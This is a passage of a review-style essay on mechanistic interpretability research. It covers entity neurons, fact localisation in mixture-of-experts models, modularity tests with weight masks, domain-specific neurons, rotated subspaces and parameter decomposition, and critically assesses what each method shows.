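In Qwen2.5-7B, researchers have found neurons that behave much like S. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond to one person, place or thing whatever the prompt says about it. Geva worked on both this study and the one on formats. The team gave the model phrases such as "The role of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", and scored each MLP neuron at the last token of the name by

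S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where z is how far the neuron's activation is from its usual value. A neuron with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 32, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 8 scores 8. The score therefore favours neurons that respond strongly and consistently.

For 99% of 200 well-known entities, the best neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. To test whether the model relies on this neuron, the team multiplied the neuron's activation by −3, which is harsher than removing it because it reverses the signal instead of deleting it. For Barack Obama's neuron, this lowered a normalised score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump was still 0.996. The same kind of test succeeded for 131 of the 200 entities.

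The team also replaced the name with "X", set the activations there to an average over many entities, and switched on one entity's neuron. On 109 questions the model could answer with the name present, its top five predictions included a right answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% with the average alone or with another entity's neuron. The team chose the signal strength separately for each entity, which they acknowledge makes the result optimistic.

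This is much tighter localisation than a mask over thousands of weights, but it locates the entity, not individual facts about it. The neuron for Obama can lead the model to the name of Obama's spouse without containing that name, since later layers can supply it. Yona and colleagues therefore call these neurons "access points". The neuron for Paris also ranked first when the city's name was in other languages, so it doesn't depend on one spelling.

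Their list of neurons suggests that the neurons match entities less closely than this implies. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the team measured the activations at that word. These neurons may therefore partly represent the word and whatever the model associates with it.

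The effect is also much weaker in other model families. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, only 40 of the 200 neurons passed the suppression test, and switching on the neuron restored the answer for 5 of those 40. In OLMo-7B, it restored the answer for 23 of 37, but suppressing a neuron also affected the entity used for comparison. Some models may spread an entity over many neurons, which a search for the single best neuron would miss.

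### Facts in mixture-of-experts models

All of these studies used models that run every neuron for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can use the router's choices to look for facts without training a mask. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, asked difficult factual questions in 12 to 42 languages. A model may answer the same question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, so they looked for experts that the router used more when the answer was right.

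To avoid picking experts with a general role, they left out the first and last few layers and any expert that was among the most heavily used for more than 5% of the questions. They also subtracted each expert's average use in each language. This left about 20 experts per question, out of roughly 6,000.

Bandarkar and colleagues then switched those experts off and asked the question again. The table shows how many correct answers became wrong.

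| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The second row is good evidence that the experts matter for particular questions rather than for factual questions in general. Bandarkar and colleagues also avoided the main problem with Elhelo and colleagues' masks by choosing the experts from the model's ordinary behaviour and using removal only to test them.

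More than half of the right answers survived when experts were switched off, and in GLM-4.5-Air only 18% of the questions became unanswerable in every language. Some wrong answers even became right, which suggests that the model can retrieve the same fact in another way. Switching experts off was also much less effective for questions the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. The method can't be applied to a fact the model knows in every language, as it may with the capital of France, because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

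Tracing a fact to particular experts also locates it only roughly. Each expert in the Qwen model has between four and five million weights, so the 17 or so experts for a typical question have nearly 80 million in total. Bandarkar and colleagues say that their method doesn't establish whether these experts "store" the fact or carry out another step in retrieving it. When they made the router favour the experts in all languages, the model's answers did not improve, probably because the experts still lacked the input they need from earlier layers.

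## Do different skills use different parts of a network?

A skill such as addition has to work on many different inputs, so a network could in principle learn it once and use the same weights every time. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested whether ordinary networks do this. They say a network specialises if it uses different weights for different functions, and reuses if it uses the same weights whenever the same function comes up. A network that did both would use one set of weights for every addition and another for every multiplication.

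### Addition and multiplication

To test for specialisation, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add and multiply two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which one to perform. Once a network was nearly perfect, they froze it and trained one mask over its individual weights using only addition problems, then another using only multiplication problems. They trained both masks with the Gumbel-sigmoid method and a sparsity penalty.

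They did this with feedforward networks, which pass their input through their layers once, and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which work in steps and carry a memory from one step to the next. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Weights left on | Feedforward, adding | Feedforward, multiplying | LSTM, adding | LSTM, multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
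| Addition mask | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| All except the addition mask | 13 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| Multiplication mask | 1 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| All except the multiplication mask | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |

Each mask on its own did its operation perfectly and failed at the other, but this doesn't show that the operations use separate weights. The penalty removes weights that addition can do without, so the addition mask could fail at multiplication even if the two operations shared most of their weights. Removing each operation's weights from the network is more informative here, and it shows much less separation. Without the addition weights, the feedforward network still got 69% on multiplication. Without the multiplication weights, it did neither operation well, and the LSTM failed at both after either removal. Part of the reason is that multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. The masks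 also overlapped most near the input and output, where the two operations use the same units.

When only the addition mask was on and the input called for multiplication, the feedforward network usually added the numbers anyway, so the mask seems to have removed the part that switches between operations and left the part that adds. In the same test, the LSTM usually gave a number that was neither the sum nor the product, which suggests to Csordás and colleagues that its two operations are more intertwined.

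### Learning the same sum twice

To test for reuse, they trained networks to take four numbers, a, b, c and d, and output both a + b and c + d. The pairs had separate input and output units, but the operation was identical, so one adder could have computed both sums. A feedforward network can't compute two sums with the same weights at once, so they gave it one pair at a time.

A mask for a + b scored 100% on a + b and 1% on c + d, which is chance. With the inverted mask, which keeps everything except those weights, the LSTM scored 2% on a + b and 100% on c + d. The feedforward network scored 20% and 94%. Masks for c + d gave roughly the reverse results, so the networks had learned the same operation twice, once for each pair.

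The inverted mask is better evidence than the 1% score. Training a mask on a + b does not reward keeping the input and output connections for c + d, so the mask would score 1% on c + d even if both pairs used the same adder. But if the pairs shared an adder, inverting the mask should have removed it and ruined both sums. Csordás and colleagues also checked that their method could detect sharing. They copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, so that the hidden layers had no information about which pair they were adding. The two masks then kept nearly the same hidden weights.

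However, each pair seems to have had more than one adder. When the team inverted a mask in the hidden layers only and left every input and output connection on, accuracy was around 90% on both pairs, including the pair whose hidden weights they had just removed. The hidden layers must therefore contain other weights that can produce the same sum. The team also checked whether masking changes the computation by applying masks to about half of a network's layers and leaving the others whole. This usually lowered accuracy only slightly, but the large feedforward network was the one exception. They suggest that this network adds by combining several pathways, which a mask on half the layers would interrupt.

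Networks also reused few weights between tasks when recognising handwritten digits. For each new task, the team shuffled the pixels in a fixed way and gave the network a new first layer. This layer could have learned to undo the shuffling, which would have let the network reuse all its later layers. But as long as it had spare capacity, the network shared less than 20% of its weights with earlier tasks.

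Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because it requires routing. To use one adder for both pairs, a network has to put numbers from different places into the same form, then send each result to the right output. In an ordinary layer, the same weights both move and transform information, and training does not favor separating the two.

### General rules and special cases

If a network doesn't reuse an adder, it may not reuse other rules either. The SCAN dataset tests this with short commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must translate into actions, such as "JUMP JUMP". Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on commands of every kind, then trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs also appeared in combinations. If the network had a general rule for "twice", the weights for that rule and for "jump"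 should have been enough to translate "jump twice".

Accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the final layer's weights for the "JUMP" output. The team concludes that the network handled different combinations with different weights, even though they all follow the same rules. Alternatively, the network may have had a general rule that the search discarded, because the penalty rewards the smallest set of weights that can handle the commands used to train the mask.

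They also found weights for single categories in image classifiers. They trained a mask on photographs of every category except one, then tested it on all of them. Accuracy on the missing category fell by 40–60% in a simple network and by almost 100% in the deeper ResNet-110, while accuracy on the other categories hardly changed. With aeroplanes left out, the masked simple network mistook many of them for birds or ships, which often have a similar blue background. But when the training photographs include no aeroplanes, a mask can also improve its score by making the answer "aeroplane" less likely, so some of the drop may come from the way the mask was trained.

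### Sub-networks for parts of a task

A single task may also combine several skills. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for sub-networks that carry out one part of a task. In one of their tasks, a network sees four pictures, each showing two shapes, and picks the odd one out. In three pictures, one shape is inside the other and touches it, and the fourth breaks this rule. The network could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or it could learn a single template for the combination.

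They froze the trained network and learned a mask for "inside" using a version of the task in which only being inside mattered. They then tested the mask on two sets of examples that followed the original rule. In one set, the odd picture broke only the "inside" condition, and in the other it broke only the "touching" condition. If the network checks the conditions separately, the sub-network should do better on the first set, and the rest of the network should do better on the second. For example, the sub-network might score 90% on the first set and 40% on the second, while the rest of the network scores 45% and 85%. If the network uses a single template, there should be no such difference.

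The results generally followed the expected pattern, but its strength varied. In ResNet-50 networks trained on a rule about number and touching, removing the sub-network for touching mostly harmed judgements about touching. The judgement about number was spread more widely, and Lepori and colleagues could not separate it in the same way. They also repeated the search on randomly initialised networks. In three cases, including this judgement about number, the results for trained networks did not differ significantly from those for random ones.

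These masks turn individual weights on or off, so the search may have created some of the ability it found. Training a mask on pictures where touching doesn't matter also rewards it for ignoring touching, so the search partly causes its failure on the second set. The removal results and the comparison with random networks together are therefore better evidence than the scores of the isolated subnetworks.

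They used a similar odd-one-out task to test a small version of BERT on grammar. In each example, three sentences had a singular subject with a singular verb, and the fourth broke this pattern. Networks that started from BERT's pretrained weights separated the parts of the task more reliably than networks trained from scratch. Pretraining had no such benefit for the image networks.

### Language and reasoning

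Brain researchers find language areas by comparing people's brain activity when they read sentences and when they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They selected the units that best distinguished sentences from such lists, and removing these units harmed performance on language tasks more than removing the same number of other units. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports that the same method gave mixed results for reasoning. One possible reason is that the method selects units by how strongly they respond, which doesn't show whether the model uses them to choose its answer.

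*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026) instead selects neurons by their effect on the answer, estimated with attribution patching. Its 46 tasks cover language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, which rely on different networks in the human brain. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different answers. In one social task, for example, a question about how Ali feels after winning a competition is paired with a copy that changes "won" to "lost".

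The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, the team kept the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The average overlap (Jaccard index) was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. For two sets of 1,500 neurons, that is about 343 shared neurons within a domain and 87 across domains. Two random sets of that size would share only one or two. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more top neurons than expected by chance, though even tasks in the same domain have mostly different ones.

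The team then removed the neurons for one task while the model worked on another, by replacing those neurons' activations with the ones from the altered version of the prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they weren't.

| Domain of the removed neurons | Number of tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost within domain | Points lost in other domains |
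|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Because formal reasoning has the most tasks, it accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs and dominates the average of 25.9. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19. Language is the most clearly separate domain. Removing its neurons hardly affected reasoning, and removing other domains' neurons lowered performance on language tasks by only 0.4 points.

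The evidence for social reasoning is much weaker. Removing social neurons lowered scores on other social tasks by 7.9 points and on tasks in other domains by 2.0, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). On social tasks, the difference between removing social neurons and removing other domains' neurons was not significant either (p = 0.146).

### How far the separation goes

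The replacement values came from altered prompts and so pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which makes these losses larger. Using averages instead in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, reduced the loss within formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 8.0 and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Removal still did more damage within each domain than outside it, but the smaller losses mean the model could still do most tasks in a domain after losing the top neurons for another task in that domain.

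The separation is also clearest for neurons with the largest estimated effects. When the team kept the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Removing these larger sets from Qwen2.5-32B lowered its scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 across them. So there is no sharp boundary between the neurons for one domain and those for another.

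The experiments removed neurons but didn't run any domain's neurons on their own, so they don't show that those neurons could do the domain's tasks alone. A few thousand neurons would probably not be enough for any of these tasks without the attention heads and earlier processing that supply their input.

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, so they might share neurons because of vocabulary rather than skill. To check this, the team automatically grouped the 46 tasks by how many neurons they shared, then measured how well the groups matched the four domains, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.78. Grouping the tasks by the words in their prompts scored 0.12, and grouping them by sentence meaning, as measured by a separate language model, scored 0.39. Being in the same domain still predicted greater neuron overlap after the team accounted for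 similarity in meaning, but much more weakly than when they accounted only for shared words.

The team also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not most of the reasoning tasks. It answered both versions of a language prompt correctly 77% of the time. In the reasoning domains it did so only 3–9% of the time, below the 25% expected by chance, because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions. GPT-2's neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the prompts alone don't produce the separation between kinds of reasoning. But GPT-2 small has less than a hundredth as many parameters as any of the other models, so it may also represent the meanings of the prompts less precisely.

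Format may explain some of the remaining overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, which gives two worked examples before the question. Elhelo and colleagues found that the components a model needs for a fact can depend on the question's format, so these tasks may share neurons because they share a template. This is less of a problem for arithmetic, because those tasks include sums in both digits and words.

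### When one circuit can do another's task

Counting shared components can also hide similarities between skills. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares circuits for ten tasks in five models. Some tasks are formal, such as producing grammatical text, and others are functional, such as reasoning or recalling facts. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with each other. By this measure, the models had no single network for language.

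Cross-task faithfulness, which the researchers measured by running one task's circuit on another task, did separate formal tasks from functional ones. This suggests that the formal tasks may share mechanisms even though their circuits look different. Similarly, in the earlier experiments on copying a sequence, circuits with different connections could do the same job. Conversely, two skills may share neurons but use different combinations of their activity.

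In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) used both measures to compare factual knowledge about gender with gender stereotypes. A model should continue "The woman is nice, isn't" with "she" because of what "woman" means. If it also continues "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she", it is relying on a stereotype. Many researchers would like to remove the stereotype and keep the factual knowledge.

Veloso and Schütze used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B. The circuits for stereotypes and facts overlapped heavily, and each could largely perform the other's task. In Llama, the circuit for predicting gender from a stereotype had a faithfulness of 1.0 on predicting gender from a pronoun, as in "She identifies as". The circuit they had found for the pronoun task itself scored lower.

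The way the team chose each circuit's size may explain that result. They enlarged each circuit in steps of 10,000 connections and stopped when it recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. A task's own circuit might therefore score only slightly above 80%, leaving room for another circuit to do better. But the result still shows that passing a test on one task is no evidence that a circuit is specific to that task.

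Removing neurons led to the same conclusion. The team zeroed the 50 neurons in Llama that most influenced stereotyped predictions. Among three possible answers, the stereotyped one's share of the probability fell from 67.7% to 47.0%. On factual questions, the right answer's share also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. Removing random neurons had no significant effect. Someone who measured only stereotypes would see an improvement and miss the loss of factual knowledge.

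These findings are consistent with the separation between language and reasoning. Predicting "she" from "woman" and predicting it from "nurse" are closely related tasks with the same output, so we should expect them to share components. Whether two skills look separate therefore depends on both how different they are and which measure is used.

### Arithmetic in symbols, text and code

Arithmetic provides a different test because the same calculation can be written in different forms. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita gave three Llama 3 models the same problems written as symbols, word problems and Python code. Earlier work had suggested that such models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer that falls within a certain range or leaves a particular remainder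 when divided by a given number.

The team first trained probes to find where the answer becomes readable in the running sum. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this happened at layer 19 of 32 for all three formats, and the team studied MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards. They ranked these neurons separately for each format by making a shortlist with attribution patching and then measuring the effect of replacing each shortlisted neuron. The three lists overlapped most at about 50–100 neurons per layer and less when they were longer, so the most influential neurons were also the most likely to be shared.

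Next, the team tested the neurons that appeared on all three lists. When they kept only these neurons in the later layers and set the others to their average values, lists of about 100–500 neurons per layer recovered nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division needed longer lists. Removing the shared neurons quickly degraded performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Both the isolation and removal tests covered only the later MLP blocks. All the attention heads and earlier layers stayed on, so the shared neurons may do only the last part of the calculation.

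These results seem to conflict with what Elhelo and colleagues found for facts. Arithmetic may depend less on format than facts do, but the two searches also had opposite goals. Naganna and colleagues kept only the neurons that all three formats used, while Elhelo and colleagues penalised any component whose removal affected another format. A model with both shared and format-specific neurons could produce both results.

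Even the shared neurons did not always respond to the same patterns. When the team classified them by the heuristics they seemed to follow, the classifications for any two formats had an average Jaccard index of 0.75, but only 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same classification in all three.

The models sometimes solved a problem in one format and failed at the same problem in another. Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction failures with about 50 neurons per layer, and 80–85% of the multiplication failures. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

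They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each format. However, the team copied activations from a successful run on the same problem, at the layers where the answer was becoming readable, so the copied activations may have supplied the answer itself. This would still show that the formats use the same neurons to produce an answer, but the original failure could have happened earlier, in components that process only symbols or only code.

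## Are neurons, attention heads and layers the right pieces to switch off?

When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights that an LSTM used for addition, the network could no longer multiply either. The two operations may depend on the same computation. Or they may be separate computations that switching off individual weights can't isolate, because one neuron can serve several functions and one function can be spread over many neurons.

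### Two signals in two neurons

Suppose a network has to keep track of two independent signals, s and t, and has two neurons to hold them. It could put s in one neuron and t in the other. It could also rotate this arrangement by 45 degrees:

neuron 1 = (s + t) / √2
neuron 2 = (s − t) / √2

This loses no information, because a later layer can recover s by adding the two neurons and dividing by √2, and t by subtracting them and dividing by √2. If s is 4 and t is 2, the neurons' values are 4.24 and 1.41. The table shows what a later layer recovers after the experimenter sets something to zero.

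| Switched off | s | t |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 3 | 3 |
| The direction of s | 0 | 2 |
| The direction of t | 4 | 0 |

The direction of s is the line along which both neurons change by the same amount. To switch it off, the experimenter subtracts the part of the activations that lies along this line, which leaves 1.41 and −1.41. Removing either neuron damages both signals, so testing neurons would suggest that the network can't separate them. Removing the directions one at a time gives a perfect double dissociation in the same network, because each removal damages only the signal carried by that direction.

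A rotation keeps its axes perpendicular, so no two of them can line up with signals whose directions are 60 degrees apart. A general linear map can also stretch and skew the space, so its axes can line up with both signals.

### Separation after a rotation

Saha, Bergen and Khosla tested these possibilities in order in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (October 2026). They multiplied a network's activations h by a matrix Q and divided the result into three blocks, one for task A, one for task B and one for everything else. At the strictest level, Q had to be a permutation, which only sorts the neurons into blocks. At the next level it could be any rotation, and at the loosest it could be any invertible linear map, with a limit on how unevenly it stretched the space. They used gradient descent to find a Q that let a simple readout produce each task's answers from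 that task's block.

To test a block, they set it to zero at every step of the computation, convert the activations back with Q⁻¹, and let the network continue. They score the result with a double-dissociation index:

DDI = max(0, min(a₁, a₂) − max(b₁, b₂))

where a₁ and a₂ are the losses of accuracy on the tasks that the two removals should harm, and b₁ and b₂ are the losses on the tasks they should spare. If one removal costs its own task 60 points and the other task 10, and the second costs 50 and 5, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

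The main experiment used recurrent networks that each had 256 neurons and learned 11 tasks from cognitive science. One task was to respond in the direction opposite a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. Some networks used the softplus function, whose output is always positive, and others used tanh, whose output is between −1 and 1.

In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied mainly with one of these two tasks. Removing neurons gave an index of 0.59, and rotation raised it to 0.73. In the tanh networks, only 30% of neurons were specialised, and removing them gave an index of 0.00. Searching for a better way to sort the neurons raised the index to only 0.08, but a rotation raised it to 0.37 and a linear map to 0.47. Earlier researchers had concluded from the neurons that tanh networks lack modular structure.

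Even a rotation was not enough on another problem, in which ten tanh networks judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Sorting and rotating gave an index near zero at every block size, while a linear map with 15 dimensions per block gave 0.28. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy on motion by about 39%, to near chance, and accuracy on colour by less than 4%. When Saha and colleagues instead removed the single direction that best predicted the motion signal, accuracy changed by less than 0.5%. As with probes, the direction that best predicts a signal may not be one the network depends on.

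Saha and colleagues applied the same approach to pretrained vision and language models, but only checked which items lie close together in each block, without removing anything. For vision, they rendered 100 scenes in 100 artistic styles. When they could only sort the neurons of an image classifier, an image's nearest neighbours in the style block were 1.1 times as likely to share its style as its nearest neighbours in the content block. With a linear map, they were 16.1 times as likely. Grammar and meaning separated in a similar way in language models. These results show that the two kinds of information can be read from different subspaces (sets of directions), which a probe could also show, but not that the models use the subspaces separately. Saha and colleagues call removal tests a natural next step.

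### Can a map find structure that the network doesn't use?

A flexible enough map might create the separation instead of finding it, much as Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear functions could match any network to any algorithm. Saha and colleagues tested whether their linear maps did this. On the motion and colour task, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261 in this test, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The method also failed, as it should, when one task was an extension of the other, such as the same comparison with a delay added. In those cases the index never exceeded 0.052.

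These controls rule out the simplest version of the objection, but a search can also mislead by combining two directions that do nothing by themselves. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden neurons:

hidden = (x, 0, x)
output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries information about x to the output. The output ignores h₁, which also varies with x, and h₂ is always zero, though changing it would change the output. Suppose the input is 1, and the experimenter replaces the activations along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ with those from a run on the input 5. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ would give the same answer, even though the direction that was swapped has no effect on the output in a normal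 run. It has an effect here because the difference in h₁ between the two runs makes h₂ nonzero.

Removal has the same problem. When the input is 1, setting the component along this direction to zero turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0. A subspace can therefore pass a removal test without carrying the signal. Saha and colleagues' controls wouldn't expose such a subspace if the search on the real answers had found one. The risk is lower because they trained each block to predict answers rather than to cause damage when removed. For the 11-task networks, however, they also kept the saved version of the map that did best on an estimate of the dissociation.

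Makelov and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, and swapped it between prompts with the names in opposite orders. A successful swap should make the model prefer the wrong name.

| Swapped | Fall in the right name's lead | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
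| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part the next matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the running sum | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the next matrices ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of the right name's lead. Removing the part of that direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero eliminated most of the effect. The matrix maps at least three quarters of the dimensions in this layer's activations to zero, so a search can draw on many of them. The direction in the running sum kept most of its effect, which suggests that the method can also find directions the model uses.

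The same effect may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing hadn't located them. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME-style edit is roughly equivalent to a swap along one direction, so it can work through a dormant direction in a layer that doesn't hold the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for a misleading direction also rejects good ones. They apply it to h₃ in the three-neuron network. After they remove the part that doesn't affect the output, swapping what remains has only 20% of the original effect. But this figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length. It has the full effect if it is scaled back up to length 1, as is usual for a swap. The remainder of the misleading direction does too, so the test can't distinguish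 the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of the two directions.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues argue that the search in GPT-2 failed, because the direction it found changes only 4.2% of answers, while similar searches on other tasks often reach around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this job in GPT-2, so one that removes half of the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion" because they regard such effects as facts about how the network represents information. Even if they are, a swap's effect alone doesn't show that a direction carries the signal in an ordinary run. Comparing it with the effect of swapping the whole component is an easy check, and the MLP direction in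 GPT-2 fails it.

### Splitting the weights

Another approach is to look for the pieces in the weights instead of the activations. Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term is a rank-one matrix made from two lists of numbers, U and V. Given an input x, the term adds U to the output, scaled by how far x extends along the direction V, so it contributes nothing if x has no component along V. Δ is the remainder left by these terms. The parts don't have to correspond to neurons or attention heads.

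In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into parts. They wanted the parts to add up to the original weights and be as simple as possible, with most of them unnecessary for any given input. They trained a second neural network to predict which parts each token needs. They allowed for 38,912 parts across the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, and the decomposition used 9,972. Each token needed 205 of these on average, or about 2%.

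Their last requirement is that removing any combination of the unneeded parts, fully or partially, doesn't change the output. Removing them all at once is a weaker test. If one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both has no effect, and a search might label both as unneeded even though removing either one would change the answer. Even a decomposition with a separate, invented part for every training text would pass the weaker test, reproducing all the outputs but explaining nothing. There are too many combinations to try, so Braun and colleagues use gradient ascent to look for the most harmful one and train the decomposition to withstand it. They call this adversarial removal.

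One of their examples shows how much the choice of test matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team froze the model's parts and searched for the smallest set that could produce "her".

| Parts kept | Others fully removed | Others removed by random amounts | Others removed adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

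The search found the six parts without adversarial removal and the 150 with it. The six parts form a plausible circuit, in which some carry the information that "princess" is female and others respond to "lost" by predicting a pronoun. They also work for "The lady lost". But they can fail to produce the right pronoun when some of the other parts are active, because they don't suppress predictions of other words. Braun and colleagues expect the same problem in much of the existing work on sub-networks, since few researchers test their results with adversarial removal.

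The six parts may still matter even though they fail the adversarial test, because the harmful combination may never occur in a normal run. Braun and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, because an adversary can exploit random interference between parts. Their own decomposition fails when the search for a harmful combination runs longer, with the KL divergence from the original model rising from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40.2 after 320. Running only the parts needed for each token also reduces the model's ability to predict text to about its level a tenth of the way through training.

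The decomposition gives a reason to doubt that attention heads are the right pieces. One head in the model's second layer puts around 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a "previous-token head". But most other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token, and a single pair of parts, spread across the heads, is largely responsible. The same head also attends to earlier punctuation through another pair. Switching it off would therefore remove only some of the layer's attention to the previous token, and would also remove some of its attention to punctuation.

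### A sub-model for CSS

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only what a chosen set of inputs needs and leave the rest of each matrix in Δ. They tested this on the Goodfire model using CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts, about 90 of which were active at a time.

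They then ran the model with only these 1,638 parts. This sub-model's KL divergence from the full model was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. When the full model is certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.6 means the sub-model gives that token a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 2 means about 14%. The sub-model handles CSS moderately well and little else. It tended to predict "the" over and over in English and "count" in Python.

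This is good evidence that the parts are close to sufficient for CSS. The failure on other languages is weaker evidence of specificity, because the method puts anything that CSS doesn't need into Δ. Removing all 1,638 parts wouldn't reliably test specificity either, since the model also uses many of them for other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead chose parts that are often active on CSS and rarely active on other text. Removing any one of the three they present made the model worse at CSS but didn't change its performance on other languages. One part was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. So the model seems to process CSS with both specialised and shared parts.

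Python programmers conventionally write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". In a 12-layer model, the team found parts specific to each phrase. Removing them stopped the model from predicting the phrase's ending but hardly changed its predictions on other text. The team then exchanged the output directions of two pairs of these parts, and the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The decomposition's training did not reward making this swap possible, so the swap is better evidence than a high reconstruction score. However, these are short memorised phrases, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect knowledge about the world to be harder to edit.

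The parts also depend on the inputs chosen. For the two import phrases in the four-layer model, the targeted method found 77 parts, while the same phrases activate 1,708 parts of the full decomposition. The targeted method can merge parts that are always active together on the chosen inputs. It can also miss backups. When the team built a small model with two attention layers that can each copy a number, the method left out many of the redundant parts. A similar check suggested that the CSS sub-model is also missing some backups.

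### The case for ordinary neurons

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be as small as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders. These autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, almost all of which are zero. Many researchers use features because they have long assumed that neurons are poor units for circuits. Arora and colleagues' roughly 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B matched circuits made of features, with no second network to train and no error from rewriting the activations.

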